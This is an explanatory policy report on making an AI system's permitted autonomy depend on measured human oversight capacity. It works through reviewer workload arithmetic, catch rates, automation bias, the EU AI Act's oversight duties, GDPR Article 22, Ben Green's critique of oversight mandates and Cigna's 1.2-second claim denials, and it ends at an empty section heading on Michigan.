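# Making permitted AI autonomy depend on demonstrated human oversight capacity

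## The question and the measures it rests on

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people watch what an AI system does and can correct or stop it. Laws and company policies that require oversight usually base the amount on how much harm the system could do. They less often base it on whether the people checking the system can keep up, or on how many mistakes those people notice.

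Suppose two hospitals install the same AI system, which reads 720 X-rays a day and drafts a report on each. They use it in the same way, so both fall into the same risk class and have the same duties. One hospital employs ten trained reviewers, who spend about five minutes on each draft, while the other employs a single reviewer, who has thirty seconds. A person signs off every report at both hospitals, and a rule based only on risk class would treat the hospitals the same. Should the hospital with one reviewer have the same freedom to use the system?

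### Permission, risk and capacity

Permitted autonomy is what an AI system may do without a person approving it first, including how much and how fast, as distinct from what it is able to do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme from the oil company ExxonMobil that grades capability and permission separately, each on five levels, so a very capable system can have a low permission level. The permission levels range from running only when a person calls on the system to acting alone within policies that people wrote beforehand. Whether people can undo the system's actions matters a good deal for permission. They can reverse a coding agent's change to a software repository, but not a command to an industrial chemical process.

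A risk tier is a class that a law or an organisation assigns to a system or use according to the harm it could do, and it determines which duties apply. Oversight capacity is how much work a given group of people can check, how quickly they can check it, and what share of errors they catch. A reviewer is anyone who checks, approves, corrects or stops what a system does, whatever their job title. This report examines capacity-linked permissions, which widen or narrow as measured oversight capacity rises or falls. For the hospital with one reviewer, such a permission might mean fewer AI drafts a day until more reviewers arrive.

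### Approving, watching and auditing

People can oversee an AI system before, during or after its actions. If they must approve each action first, the system can go no faster than its reviewers. If they monitor it instead, the system acts on its own while someone watches and can intervene. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a framework for AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) describes a version of monitoring in which an accountable person sets limits in advance, a supervisor can veto actions as they happen, and people audit a sample afterwards. This approach suits actions that people can reverse before much damage occurs. Auditing alone takes the least time per case and can prevent further errors, but it comes too late for anyone an error has already harmed.

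Large organisations tend to need several of these at once. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) imagine a hospital where a radiologist corrects an AI-written report for one patient, a system designer watches for a decline in the model's performance across many patients, and a compliance officer can order retraining. For Gaube and colleagues, the whole arrangement is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe, and merely having a person present is not enough.

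Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish more sharply between control and oversight. Control is operational and acts before or during the system's work to prevent a failure, as when a reviewer must approve a report before its release. Oversight either reviews what happened or works at the level of policy and governance. It detects failures, repairs them or gives managers a reason to avoid the next one. Monitoring falls between the two, because someone who spots a problem still needs a means of control to stop it. A hospital with excellent audits may therefore have no way to stop a bad report before its release. Regulations, including the EU AI Act, use "oversight" loosely for both, and "oversight capacity" in this report follows that broad usage.

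### Staffing, turnaround and catch rate

How many cases a group of people can check follows from simple arithmetic:

cases per day = reviewers × working minutes ÷ minutes per case

Suppose each reviewer has six hours a day, or 360 minutes, for the task. At five minutes per draft, the well-staffed hospital's ten reviewers can check 720 drafts a day (10 × 360 ÷ 5). The hospital with one reviewer can check 72 at the same depth, and can check 720 only by cutting the time for each to thirty seconds.

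*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a paper about institutions such as patent offices that face large numbers of AI-assisted submissions, writes the same limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. Beyond that limit, reviewers leave some items unread or read all of them less thoroughly, and either way they are less likely to catch an error. Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, but patent examination provides some evidence for it. Promotions that left examiners fewer hours per application led to less searching, more patents granted, and lower average validity among those patents.

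The review load also depends on the system. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to qualify AI agents for business use, tests the agent together with its reviewers and treats the reviewers' success rate as something to measure or explicitly assume. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a result from that work in which two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points needed human review of 39.2% and 29.6% of cases to reach the same 76% reliability. At 720 cases a day and five minutes per review, the first system would need roughly four reviewers and the second roughly three.

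Staffing is the first thing to count, and an inspector can check it against a rota. But a headcount doesn't show how long each reviewer spends on a case, or whether anyone is on duty when urgent X-rays come in at three in the morning.

Turnaround, the time from a request for human review to a human answer, partly measures this. It needs to be compared with the time in which harm occurs, since two hours may be fine for a routine chest X-ray but too slow for a collapsed lung. Manheim and Homewood list a mismatch between the two among the ways supervision fails, and they count the time a person needs to understand the situation as well as the time to react. A short turnaround can also be a bad sign, since the fastest way to answer is to approve everything. The overstretched reviewer, who spends thirty seconds on each draft, may well have a shorter turnaround than the careful ones.

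The catch rate is the share of harmful or wrong outputs that a reviewer stops. It is the most direct measure of what oversight is for, but also the hardest to get, because nobody has a list of the errors that everyone missed. One solution is to plant known mistakes in a reviewer's normal work. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, 4 of which contained planted errors. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors. That is a catch rate of about 25% to 35%, yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

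An example with invented numbers shows why the catch rate matters. Suppose that 2.5% of the X-ray drafts at each hospital, 18 a day, contain a serious mistake, and that reviewers catch 90% of these at the well-staffed hospital and 50% at the one-reviewer hospital. Reviewers then miss about two mistakes a day at the well-staffed hospital and nine at the other. The logs record only the mistakes that reviewers caught, about sixteen a day at the well-staffed hospital and nine at the one-reviewer hospital. A manager who reads only the logs will conclude that the AI works better at the one-reviewer hospital, where the checking is worse. Naito makes the general point that institutions respond to the errors they observe and get no feedback from the ones they don't detect.

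A good catch rate can mislead by itself. A reviewer who rejects everything scores 100%, so the rate should be reported with the share of good outputs wrongly rejected. It also covers only the cases that a reviewer looks at. Manheim and Homewood suggest a simple metric in the absence of a better one, which is to multiply coverage (the share of cases checked), detection (the share of errors noticed in those cases) and remediation (the share of noticed errors corrected). If the lone reviewer read 72 drafts properly and approved the rest unread, the product would be 10% × 90% × 100%, or 9%. Skimming all 720 with a catch rate of 50% would give 100% × 50% × 100%, or 50%. Skimming scores higher here only because of the assumed 50% catch rate, which a hospital cannot know for its own reviewer without testing.

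Some official guidance already lists these measures together. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes a maximum workload per shift, average reaction time, error detection rates and planted anomalies. The checklist is a self-assessment and does not tie the results to what a system may do.

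### What the numbers miss

Even with enough time, a reviewer can be unable to help. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) draws four conditions from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues: the system must offer a means to intervene, and the reviewer needs relevant information, real authority to override and intentions that fit the role. When the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. The 2026 checklist calls for "stop-the-line" authority, the right to halt an entire system without fear of reprisal.

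Skill is a separate matter, and Ghanem would test it by having reviewers do the task unaided. Then there is independent information. A reviewer who sees only the AI's draft, or reads it before looking at the X-ray, tends to go wrong where the AI did. Ghanem expresses this with a formula from software reliability. Let b be the chance that the system makes an error on a given case and t the chance that the checker misses it. The share of cases in which an error escapes both is

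average b × average t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is the additional share of errors that gets through because the same cases are hard for both the system and the checker. If it is zero, the two fail independently. In practice, one can compare how often reviewers miss the system's own errors with how often they miss errors planted independently of it. Suppose they miss 10% of planted errors and 30% of real ones, a ratio of 3. Of 18 real errors a day, they would then miss about five, rather than the two expected from the planted-error test. A catch rate measured on planted errors is therefore reliable only to the extent that those errors resemble real ones.

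### Automation bias and the vigilance decrement

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. With a wrong suggestion, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The setting was artificial and the error rate high, so those numbers don't carry over directly to a clinic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when correcting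 took extra work. Training doesn't seem to eliminate the bias. NEJM Clinician reports a trial in which 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and those who received advice with deliberate errors still did worse than those who received sound advice. Of the studies in the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not, and the evidence was much weaker where experts did tasks from their own jobs. This variation is a reason to measure automation bias in the reviewers who do the work.

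The vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's ability to notice rare problems during long monitoring. It can occur even when the person does not place too much trust in the system. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace its laboratory study to Norman Mackworth, whose experiments from 1948 found a robust drop in detection after the first half hour. *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* notes later work in which the decline began after as little as five minutes, depending on the task. In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, while urging people to pay attention had no effect. Psychologists still disagree about what declines. Observers may become worse at telling a problem from normal activity, demand stronger evidence before they report one, or stop looking for a while.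 Whatever the cause, monitoring late in a shift is less effective than the formula in a workload rule assumes. A better AI system can make monitoring harder still, because its errors are rarer and people miss a larger share of rare errors.

### Four positions

One position is that an AI system's permissions should depend only on its risk tier. A wrong X-ray report can do the same harm whoever is on duty, and a tier gives every hospital the same requirements, known in advance. The hospital must still arrange staffing and training, but these do not determine what the system may do.

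Another would let capacity alone decide: the system may do as much as its reviewers can show they can check. Naito's proposal for patent offices, courts and scientific journals is close to this. It caps how much enters review by counting features such as pages and claims, without judging the content. Naito does not extend the argument to diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, since a hospital controls its own caseload and better supervision may keep pace there.

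A combined rule would use both. For example, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum review load per reviewer for each risk tier.

The remaining position assigns most of the checking to tested automated tools and a smaller role to people. Ghanem argues that at high volume, auditing a sample of a system's actions within firm limits would catch more errors than approving every action, but presents this as a hypothesis that an experiment could refute. People would still decide what the system is for, answer for what it does and be able to halt it. Naito objects to the general idea that AI can verify AI, because a checker that is also probabilistic needs checking too. Ghanem accepts part of this objection and prefers conventional analysis software and formal proofs to AI checkers wherever those methods cover the error. Where they don't, Ghanem would require measurements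 showing that the AI checker does not share the blind spots of the system it checks.

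## The EU AI Act: oversight required by risk tier

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes close to the view that the duties attached to an AI system should depend only on its risk tier. It bans a few uses of AI, sets a long list of duties for "high-risk" systems and leaves most others with few obligations. Human oversight is one of the high-risk duties, and the Act splits it between the provider, which develops a system and sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system in its work. In the X-ray example, a software company would be the provider and the two hospitals would be deployers. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa also require people to take part in some automated decisions. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes those rules as less specific, citing Ben Green's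 survey of oversight policies.

### How a system becomes high-risk

Article 6 classifies AI systems as high-risk in two ways. The first applies when the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. Software that drafts X-ray reports would normally be high-risk for this reason, as a medical device. The second applies to the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts and elections.

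A provider whose system has a use covered by Annex III can still argue that the system is harmless, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must then document its reasoning and register the system, and it cannot use this exemption if the system profiles people. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text. Among other changes, the amendments narrowed the product route, so AI used only for convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

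The Act classifies a system by what its provider intends it for, so both hospitals would get the same classification before either had hired a reviewer. One of the Annex III exemptions does mention human review. It covers systems that look for patterns in decisions people have already made, provided they don't replace or influence the earlier human assessment without "proper human review", though the Act doesn't define "proper".

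### What the provider must build in

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* (wording as of 27 July 2026). The provider can build an oversight measure into the system, such as a screen that withholds a draft report until someone has opened the X-ray. It can also specify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as a second reading of certain images.

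Whichever it chooses, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override or disregard it, and stop the system safely. A lone reviewer could meet all five requirements and still have only thirty seconds to review each draft. The automation bias requirement is also rather weak because it calls only for awareness, and even the physicians with 20 hours of AI training did worse when the advice contained errors.

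Article 14 requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so two high-risk systems may need different amounts of it. The provider decides how much oversight to arrange based on the system's autonomy. Under a capacity-linked permission, the system's autonomy would instead be limited by how much oversight the available reviewers can provide.

### What the deployer must do

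The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the deployer's duties. A hospital must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and report serious incidents. If it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

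The duty to suspend makes permission depend on how the system performs in practice, but it allows nothing between full use and suspension, and it applies only once the deployer suspects a problem. A hospital that never measures how often its staff catch the system's errors may have no reason to suspect one.

Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. Reviewers are one of those resources, so on a plain reading the hospital decides how many to employ.

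### Two people for each biometric match

Article 14(5) is the closest the Act comes to setting a minimum number of staff. It covers remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance without their active involvement, typically by comparing faces on camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Recital 73, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that the two may work for different organisations and that one may be the person operating the system.

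If each of the two checks on a match takes three minutes, two people with 360 minutes each per day can clear 120 matches a day. A deployer with only one qualified person and no outside help cannot act on any matches. To that extent, the rule ties use to staffing. But it sets no minimum time for a check, and if each check takes ten seconds, the same two people can clear 2,160 matches a day.

The value of the second person depends on how independently the two work. If each misses 20% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, 4% get past both, compared with 20% if the second person simply agrees with the first. The EDPS distinguishes a sequential check, in which the second person reviews the first one's decision, from a parallel check, in which neither knows what the other decided. The word "separately" in Article 14(5) seems to favour the parallel kind, although a blurred image could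 still mislead both people.

The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border agencies are obvious users of this technology, so governments can remove the requirement in some of the places where it would matter most.

### No caseload, deadline or catch rate

The Act sets no maximum caseload, turnaround limit or minimum catch rate for reviewers, and it does not require more reviewers as use grows. If the one-reviewer hospital doubled its workload to 1,440 X-rays a day, its reviewer would have fifteen seconds for each, but the hospital's legal duties would not change.

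Article 27 requires public bodies and some private deployers, such as lenders that score people's credit, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most Annex III systems. They must describe how often they will use the system and how they will carry out human oversight, but they need not show that the oversight is enough for that frequency of use. By contrast, EU rules on content moderation require very large platforms to publish how many moderators they have.

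### Could "support" mean enough reviewers?

A regulator or court might still find a capacity duty in the existing wording, and "support" is a more promising basis for it than "competence". A radiologist is as competent with thirty seconds as with five minutes. Article 26 lists support separately from competence, training and authority, so it should cover something more, plausibly time and colleagues. What support is "necessary" must also depend on the task, and checking 720 drafts takes more than checking 72. On this reading, the hospital with one reviewer is probably in breach of Article 26 even if no patient has been harmed.

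The main objection is that deployers are free to organise their own resources. Legislators also included a number in Article 14(5), which suggests that they left numbers out elsewhere on purpose. Under the AI literacy duty as revised in 2026, a deployer must support its staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. That duty is separate from the duty to assign competent overseers and doesn't weaken it, but the revision makes it slightly harder to infer that the Act requires reviewers to reach a test score.

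The provider's instructions are a stronger basis for linking permitted use to oversight capacity. Suppose the software company tests its product with radiologists and finds that they miss many more errors when they have less than three minutes per draft. It could specify a limit of 120 drafts per reviewer per day as an oversight measure for deployers. Article 26 would then oblige hospitals to respect the limit, because they may choose how to carry out the provider's measures but may not ignore them. A hospital with one reviewer could process 120 drafts a day, and a hospital with ten could process 1,200. Permitted use would then depend on oversight capacity under existing law, although capacity would be measured by headcount and not by how well a hospital's own reviewers perform. Providers have a commercial reason to avoid setting a strict limit, since it would make their product more expensive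 to use than a rival's.

The requirement of "necessary support" can therefore probably be applied in extreme cases, but it does not settle whether a hospital with six reviewers needs a seventh. Official guidance could settle this, and the 2026 amendments added Article 26 to the provisions on which the Commission must issue guidelines, which already included Article 14. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification do not fill the gap. As datalawgy explains in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, they cover only whether a system is high-risk and are not binding.

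### When the duties apply

As of December 2026, the high-risk duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for products, but the amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both dates. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I, which would include the X-ray software. The amendments did not change the text of Articles 14 or 26.

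Many systems already in use will stay exempt for longer. The Act will cover a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Suppose a private hospital starts using the X-ray software in 2027 and dismisses nine of its ten reviewers in 2029. The dismissals would not bring the system under the Act, because they don't change its design.

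The oversight duty for medical devices may also change before it applies. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product laws give equivalent protection, and it may limit the AI Act's requirements there, including those of Article 14.

### A draft standard, and how to test oversight

The postponement gives European standards bodies time to finish their work, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a standard's reference, authorities will assume that a provider following that standard meets the matching legal requirements, which is called a presumption of conformity.

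DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the German edition of prEN 18229-3, the draft European standard on human oversight. DIN, Germany's standards institute, published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The part on risk management has clauses headed "Reaction timeframe" and "Overload and conflict", so the draft covers turnaround and workload, which the Act leaves out. A later clause is headed "Testing for automation bias", and for remote biometric identification the draft also covers the independence and competency of reviewers. But DIN describes the draft as primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. The presumption of conformity likewise covers Article 14's requirements for the system, so a hospital could not rely on it to show that its reviewers have enough support.

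Langer and colleagues describe tests of human oversight that range from checklists to experiments. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that a stop button exists and that someone has told the reviewers about automation bias. In an experiment, reviewers would monitor the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether the reviewers noticed errors and overrode them correctly. The experiment measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it is expensive, needs specialists in human behaviour, and may produce results that don't apply to another workplace. It is also unclear whether an employer should repeat it after every software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment where the results are unclear. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation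 can always defend its choice afterwards as the best one possible.

*Human oversight guideline* (2025), a non-binding document from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, recommends a "forced error" mode in which the system makes deliberate mistakes. For example, an insulin pump system might propose an unsuitable dose, and the doctor would have to notice it, mark it as wrong and enter the right one. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, since a deliberate error in live use could cause a real one. The precaution makes sense for insulin, but doctors who know they are in a test may check more carefully than usual, so the results could overstate how often they catch errors in practice. The guideline also recommends that a person validate every action in high-risk uses, even at high volume, but doesn't explain how to calculate how many people this would take.

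### Three other mandates

Article 22 of the EU's older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The article makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person affected can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

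The word "solely" in Article 22 once seemed to let a company avoid the rule by having an employee approve each result. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made that harder. The case involved a woman whom a lender had refused a loan and SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scored how likely people were to repay their debts. The Court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Having a person involved at the lender did not by itself change that. What a company may do under Article 22 therefore depends partly on how much its human decision-makers contribute. This comes closer than anything in Article 14 to making permission depend on oversight capacity, but the judgment provides no measure of that contribution, so a court would have to assess it case by case.

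Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which covers federal government departments, is much closer to a pure tier rule. A department answers a questionnaire that places its system at one of four impact levels. At the lower two levels, the system may decide without direct human involvement, while at the upper two a person must make the final decision. The level does not depend on how good the department's officials are at finding errors or whether they are overworked.

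California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated decisions that define human involvement, and businesses must comply with them from January 2027. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If nobody meets these conditions, a business that uses automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing or loans, must notify people and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. The one-reviewer hospital would struggle to show that anyone could analyse an X-ray draft and other relevant information in thirty seconds. Like GDPR, though, the definition sets no minimum review time or catch rate.

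Government use of AI in the US raises the same difficulty. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that policy debates focus on whether a person can technically intervene and neglect whether that person is in a position to scrutinise anything. Spatola reports research in which people who got direct answers from a system relied on it more over time and then missed even obvious errors. A test on a reviewer's first day would not detect that decline, so Spatola recommends testing people again after repeated exposure to the system.

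### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The EDPS's 2025 paper on human oversight lists twelve assumptions that organisations and lawmakers tend to make. Two are about the technology, seven are about how people and technology interact, and three are about the people themselves.

| Concerns | Mistaken assumption | What can happen instead |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | The system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected | It meets unusual lighting, damaged road signs or other surprises |
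| Technology | The system will hand unusual cases to a person | It fails to recognise the case as unusual or has no way to hand it over |
| Interaction | Automation does not influence human judgement | People lean towards the machine's answer |
| Interaction | A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | The person accepts the output because a machine produced it |
| Interaction | Reviewers have the authority to decide | They fear the consequences of an override or feel unqualified |
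| Interaction | People and machines work better together | The combination has the weaknesses of both |
| Interaction | Reviewers have the means to override the system | The controls are slow, unclear or missing |
| Interaction | Explanations improve oversight | A simple explanation makes a wrong answer more convincing |
| Interaction | Oversight can make up for a faulty system | Subtle errors get past even trained reviewers |
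| People | Reviewers know what to do | Their employer has given them no clear procedure |
| People | Reviewers are able to do the task | They are distracted or cannot take over at short notice |
| People | Reviewers have suitable intentions | Their targets reward speed over accuracy |

The AI Act guards against some of these. It requires that reviewers have authority and a way to override and stop the system, and its separate accuracy requirements mean a provider cannot simply leave a faulty product for reviewers to correct. Its provisions on interpretation are less reassuring. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their choices became less accurate when the system recommended the wrong treatment with a simple explanation.

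Extra staff would not solve every problem on the list. The EDPS also cites a study by the Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with advice from an AI system. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Adding more such reviewers would increase capacity, but they could still approve the same unfair decisions.

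The EDPS goes further than the Act by recommending that organisations give reviewers enough time for the task. Confirming that a photograph shows someone driving, for example, is quicker than judging whether it shows an offence, so a single caseload limit for all high-risk systems would fit badly. Any limit would have to come from the provider, a sector's own rules or tests at the workplace. The EDPS also presents legal scholar Johann Laux's proposal that organisations publish the results of empirical tests of their human oversight. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires this.

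### The case for tiers

Risk tiers let companies and hospitals plan ahead, which would be harder if permission depended on measured oversight. A software company knows the duties attached to its product before designing it, and a hospital knows them before signing a contract. If permission depended on the share of AI errors that reviewers caught last month, two absent reviewers could lower that share enough to stop a hospital from using software it had paid for, just when it was short-staffed.

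Tiers are also easy to administer, because an authority can usually classify a system from its intended purpose and documents, without visiting every workplace. Testing reviewers takes time away from their reviews, and small organisations would find it hardest to pay for. Langer and colleagues expect uncertainty about compliance to burden small businesses most, even under the present rules.

The other attraction is equal treatment. A rural clinic has the same duties as a university hospital, and neither can avoid requirements for data quality or accuracy by showing that its reviewers are excellent. This matters because reviewers who catch most errors in one test may not keep doing so, while a well-built system helps everyone who uses it.

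These arguments are strongest for the provider's duties, since every customer receives the same product. They are weaker for the deployer's duties. The two X-ray hospitals have the same duties, but patients are less protected at the one where reviewers miss far more mistakes. The duties are also less predictable than they look if a hospital cannot tell from the phrase "necessary support" how many people to hire. A fixed caseload limit in the provider's instructions would keep most of the advantages of a tier, because a hospital could plan around it and an inspector could check it against the rota and the logs.

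## Human review in public agencies and health insurance

A human oversight rule, such as Article 14, protects people only if reviewers can do what it requires. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan compared the requirements in 41 policy documents on algorithms in government with research on how people behave when a computer advises them. Green concluded that people mostly cannot oversee algorithms as these policies require, and that the policies make faulty systems look safer than they are.

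### Forty-one policies

Of the 41 documents, 23 were laws or bills and eight were official guidance. The other ten concerned risk scores that US judges see for criminal defendants and a score that helps child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which families to investigate. Both kinds of tool are disputed. Green found the documents by searching recent legislation, academic papers, news stories and vendors' material, so they are not a random sample of the world's rules.

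Green identified each document's central principle. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress human discretion, for example by stating that judges may depart from a risk score. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input. None defines the term precisely, but they suggest that reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it, and weigh all the relevant information themselves.

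Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions invite token human approval, as Article 22 of the GDPR did. They also change little in courts or child welfare, where a person usually makes the final decision already.

Discretion also has a poor record. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London, where police judged matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges have made the opposite error, often overriding recommendations to release defendants before trial. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. A high override rate is weak evidence of good oversight, because the overrides may be worse than the recommendations.

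On "meaningful" input, Green shares the EDPS's concern that explanations can make wrong advice more convincing, but sees a deeper problem in asking staff to check an algorithm's predictions when the agency adopted it because it predicts better than they do. This argument is strongest for predictions such as the chance that a defendant will be arrested again, because nothing in the file settles the answer. It is weaker where an official can look up the fact, for example by asking an employer whether someone worked in a certain week.

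Green's second finding is about legitimacy. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because there is no reason to use the score unless it is allowed to change some sentences, and then someone has to show that judges can correct its mistakes.

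The requirement can also shift blame from leaders to the staff below them. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective could have investigated more carefully, but the department's leaders had chosen to use the system.

### Evidence before adoption

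Green would require an agency to prove its case for a system in two stages before adopting it. Green doesn't want agencies to remove the human reviewer and let the algorithm decide.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report on whether the algorithm should be used in the decision at all. Green would rule out some uses, including police facial recognition, however accurate the system was. For the rest, the answer depends on how much individual judgement the decision requires and how well the algorithm has performed in rigorous, open tests. A trustworthy algorithm could make most routine decisions that follow fixed rules. Decisions that need a lot of discretion should not involve an untrustworthy algorithm at all. For cases between these two, people would decide alone unless research showed that the algorithm improved their decisions.

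If people are to oversee the algorithm, the report must also contain evidence that they can do so. Green suggests starting with cheap laboratory experiments on members of the public, then repeating them with the officials who would do the work. The agency would also need a plan for monitoring its reviewers after launch. None of the 41 policies required an agency to test people and the algorithm together before using it.

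The second stage is public approval. A city department could ask its elected council for approval, as departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, already must for surveillance technology. A state or federal agency could publish the report, take comments and answer them.

Green's proposal links permission to oversight capacity at the moment of adoption, because an agency that can't show working oversight can't use the system. After passing its tests with twenty reviewers, an agency might dismiss ten of them or double the number of cases. Green's monitoring plan might reveal the problem, but nothing in the proposal automatically reduces what the system may do.

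### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

Private companies can have the same problem. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the US, based on internal records and interviews with former staff. Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's PXDX system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for each illness. If a claim didn't match the list, the system sent it to a company doctor for denial.

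Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said signing fifty took about ten seconds.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours to review, so one doctor spending six hours a day on them could finish in under four weeks. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, which would occupy about 100 doctors for two months. According to the records, one medical director, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, which would have taken her more than six years at five minutes per claim.

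Cigna could presumably have hired more doctors. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each denial by hand would have required many more medical directors and raised administrative costs. Each month, the company sent its medical directors a spreadsheet showing how many PXDX cases they had cleared.

Appeals would have exposed few of the mistakes. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PXDX denial. If, for illustration, 10% of the 300,000 denials were wrong, 30,000 patients would have received a bill they didn't owe, and about 1,500 of them would have appealed.

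Nick van Terheyden, a physician, was one patient who did appeal. Cigna had denied coverage for a $350 blood test that confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, though one would have been hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer read the file and overturned the decision seven months after the test. The second doctor's mistake is harder to blame on batch processing because the denial letter referred to the patient's records.

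Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PXDX speeds up payment for routine screenings, that it was incorrect to say doctors could reject claims without examining them, and that, because the review comes after treatment, no patient loses care. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, then sued the company in federal court in California. They alleged that Cigna had broken a state rule requiring a thorough, fair and objective review of each claim, according to The Hospitalist. California has since tightened its law. Under its Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or other qualified clinician may issue a denial based on medical necessity, and they must consider the patient's own clinical history. That should rule out signing a batch of unopened files.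 But the Act sets no minimum review time or caseload limit, so an insurer could still give its doctors far too little time.

### Michigan's fraud findings, with and without investigators

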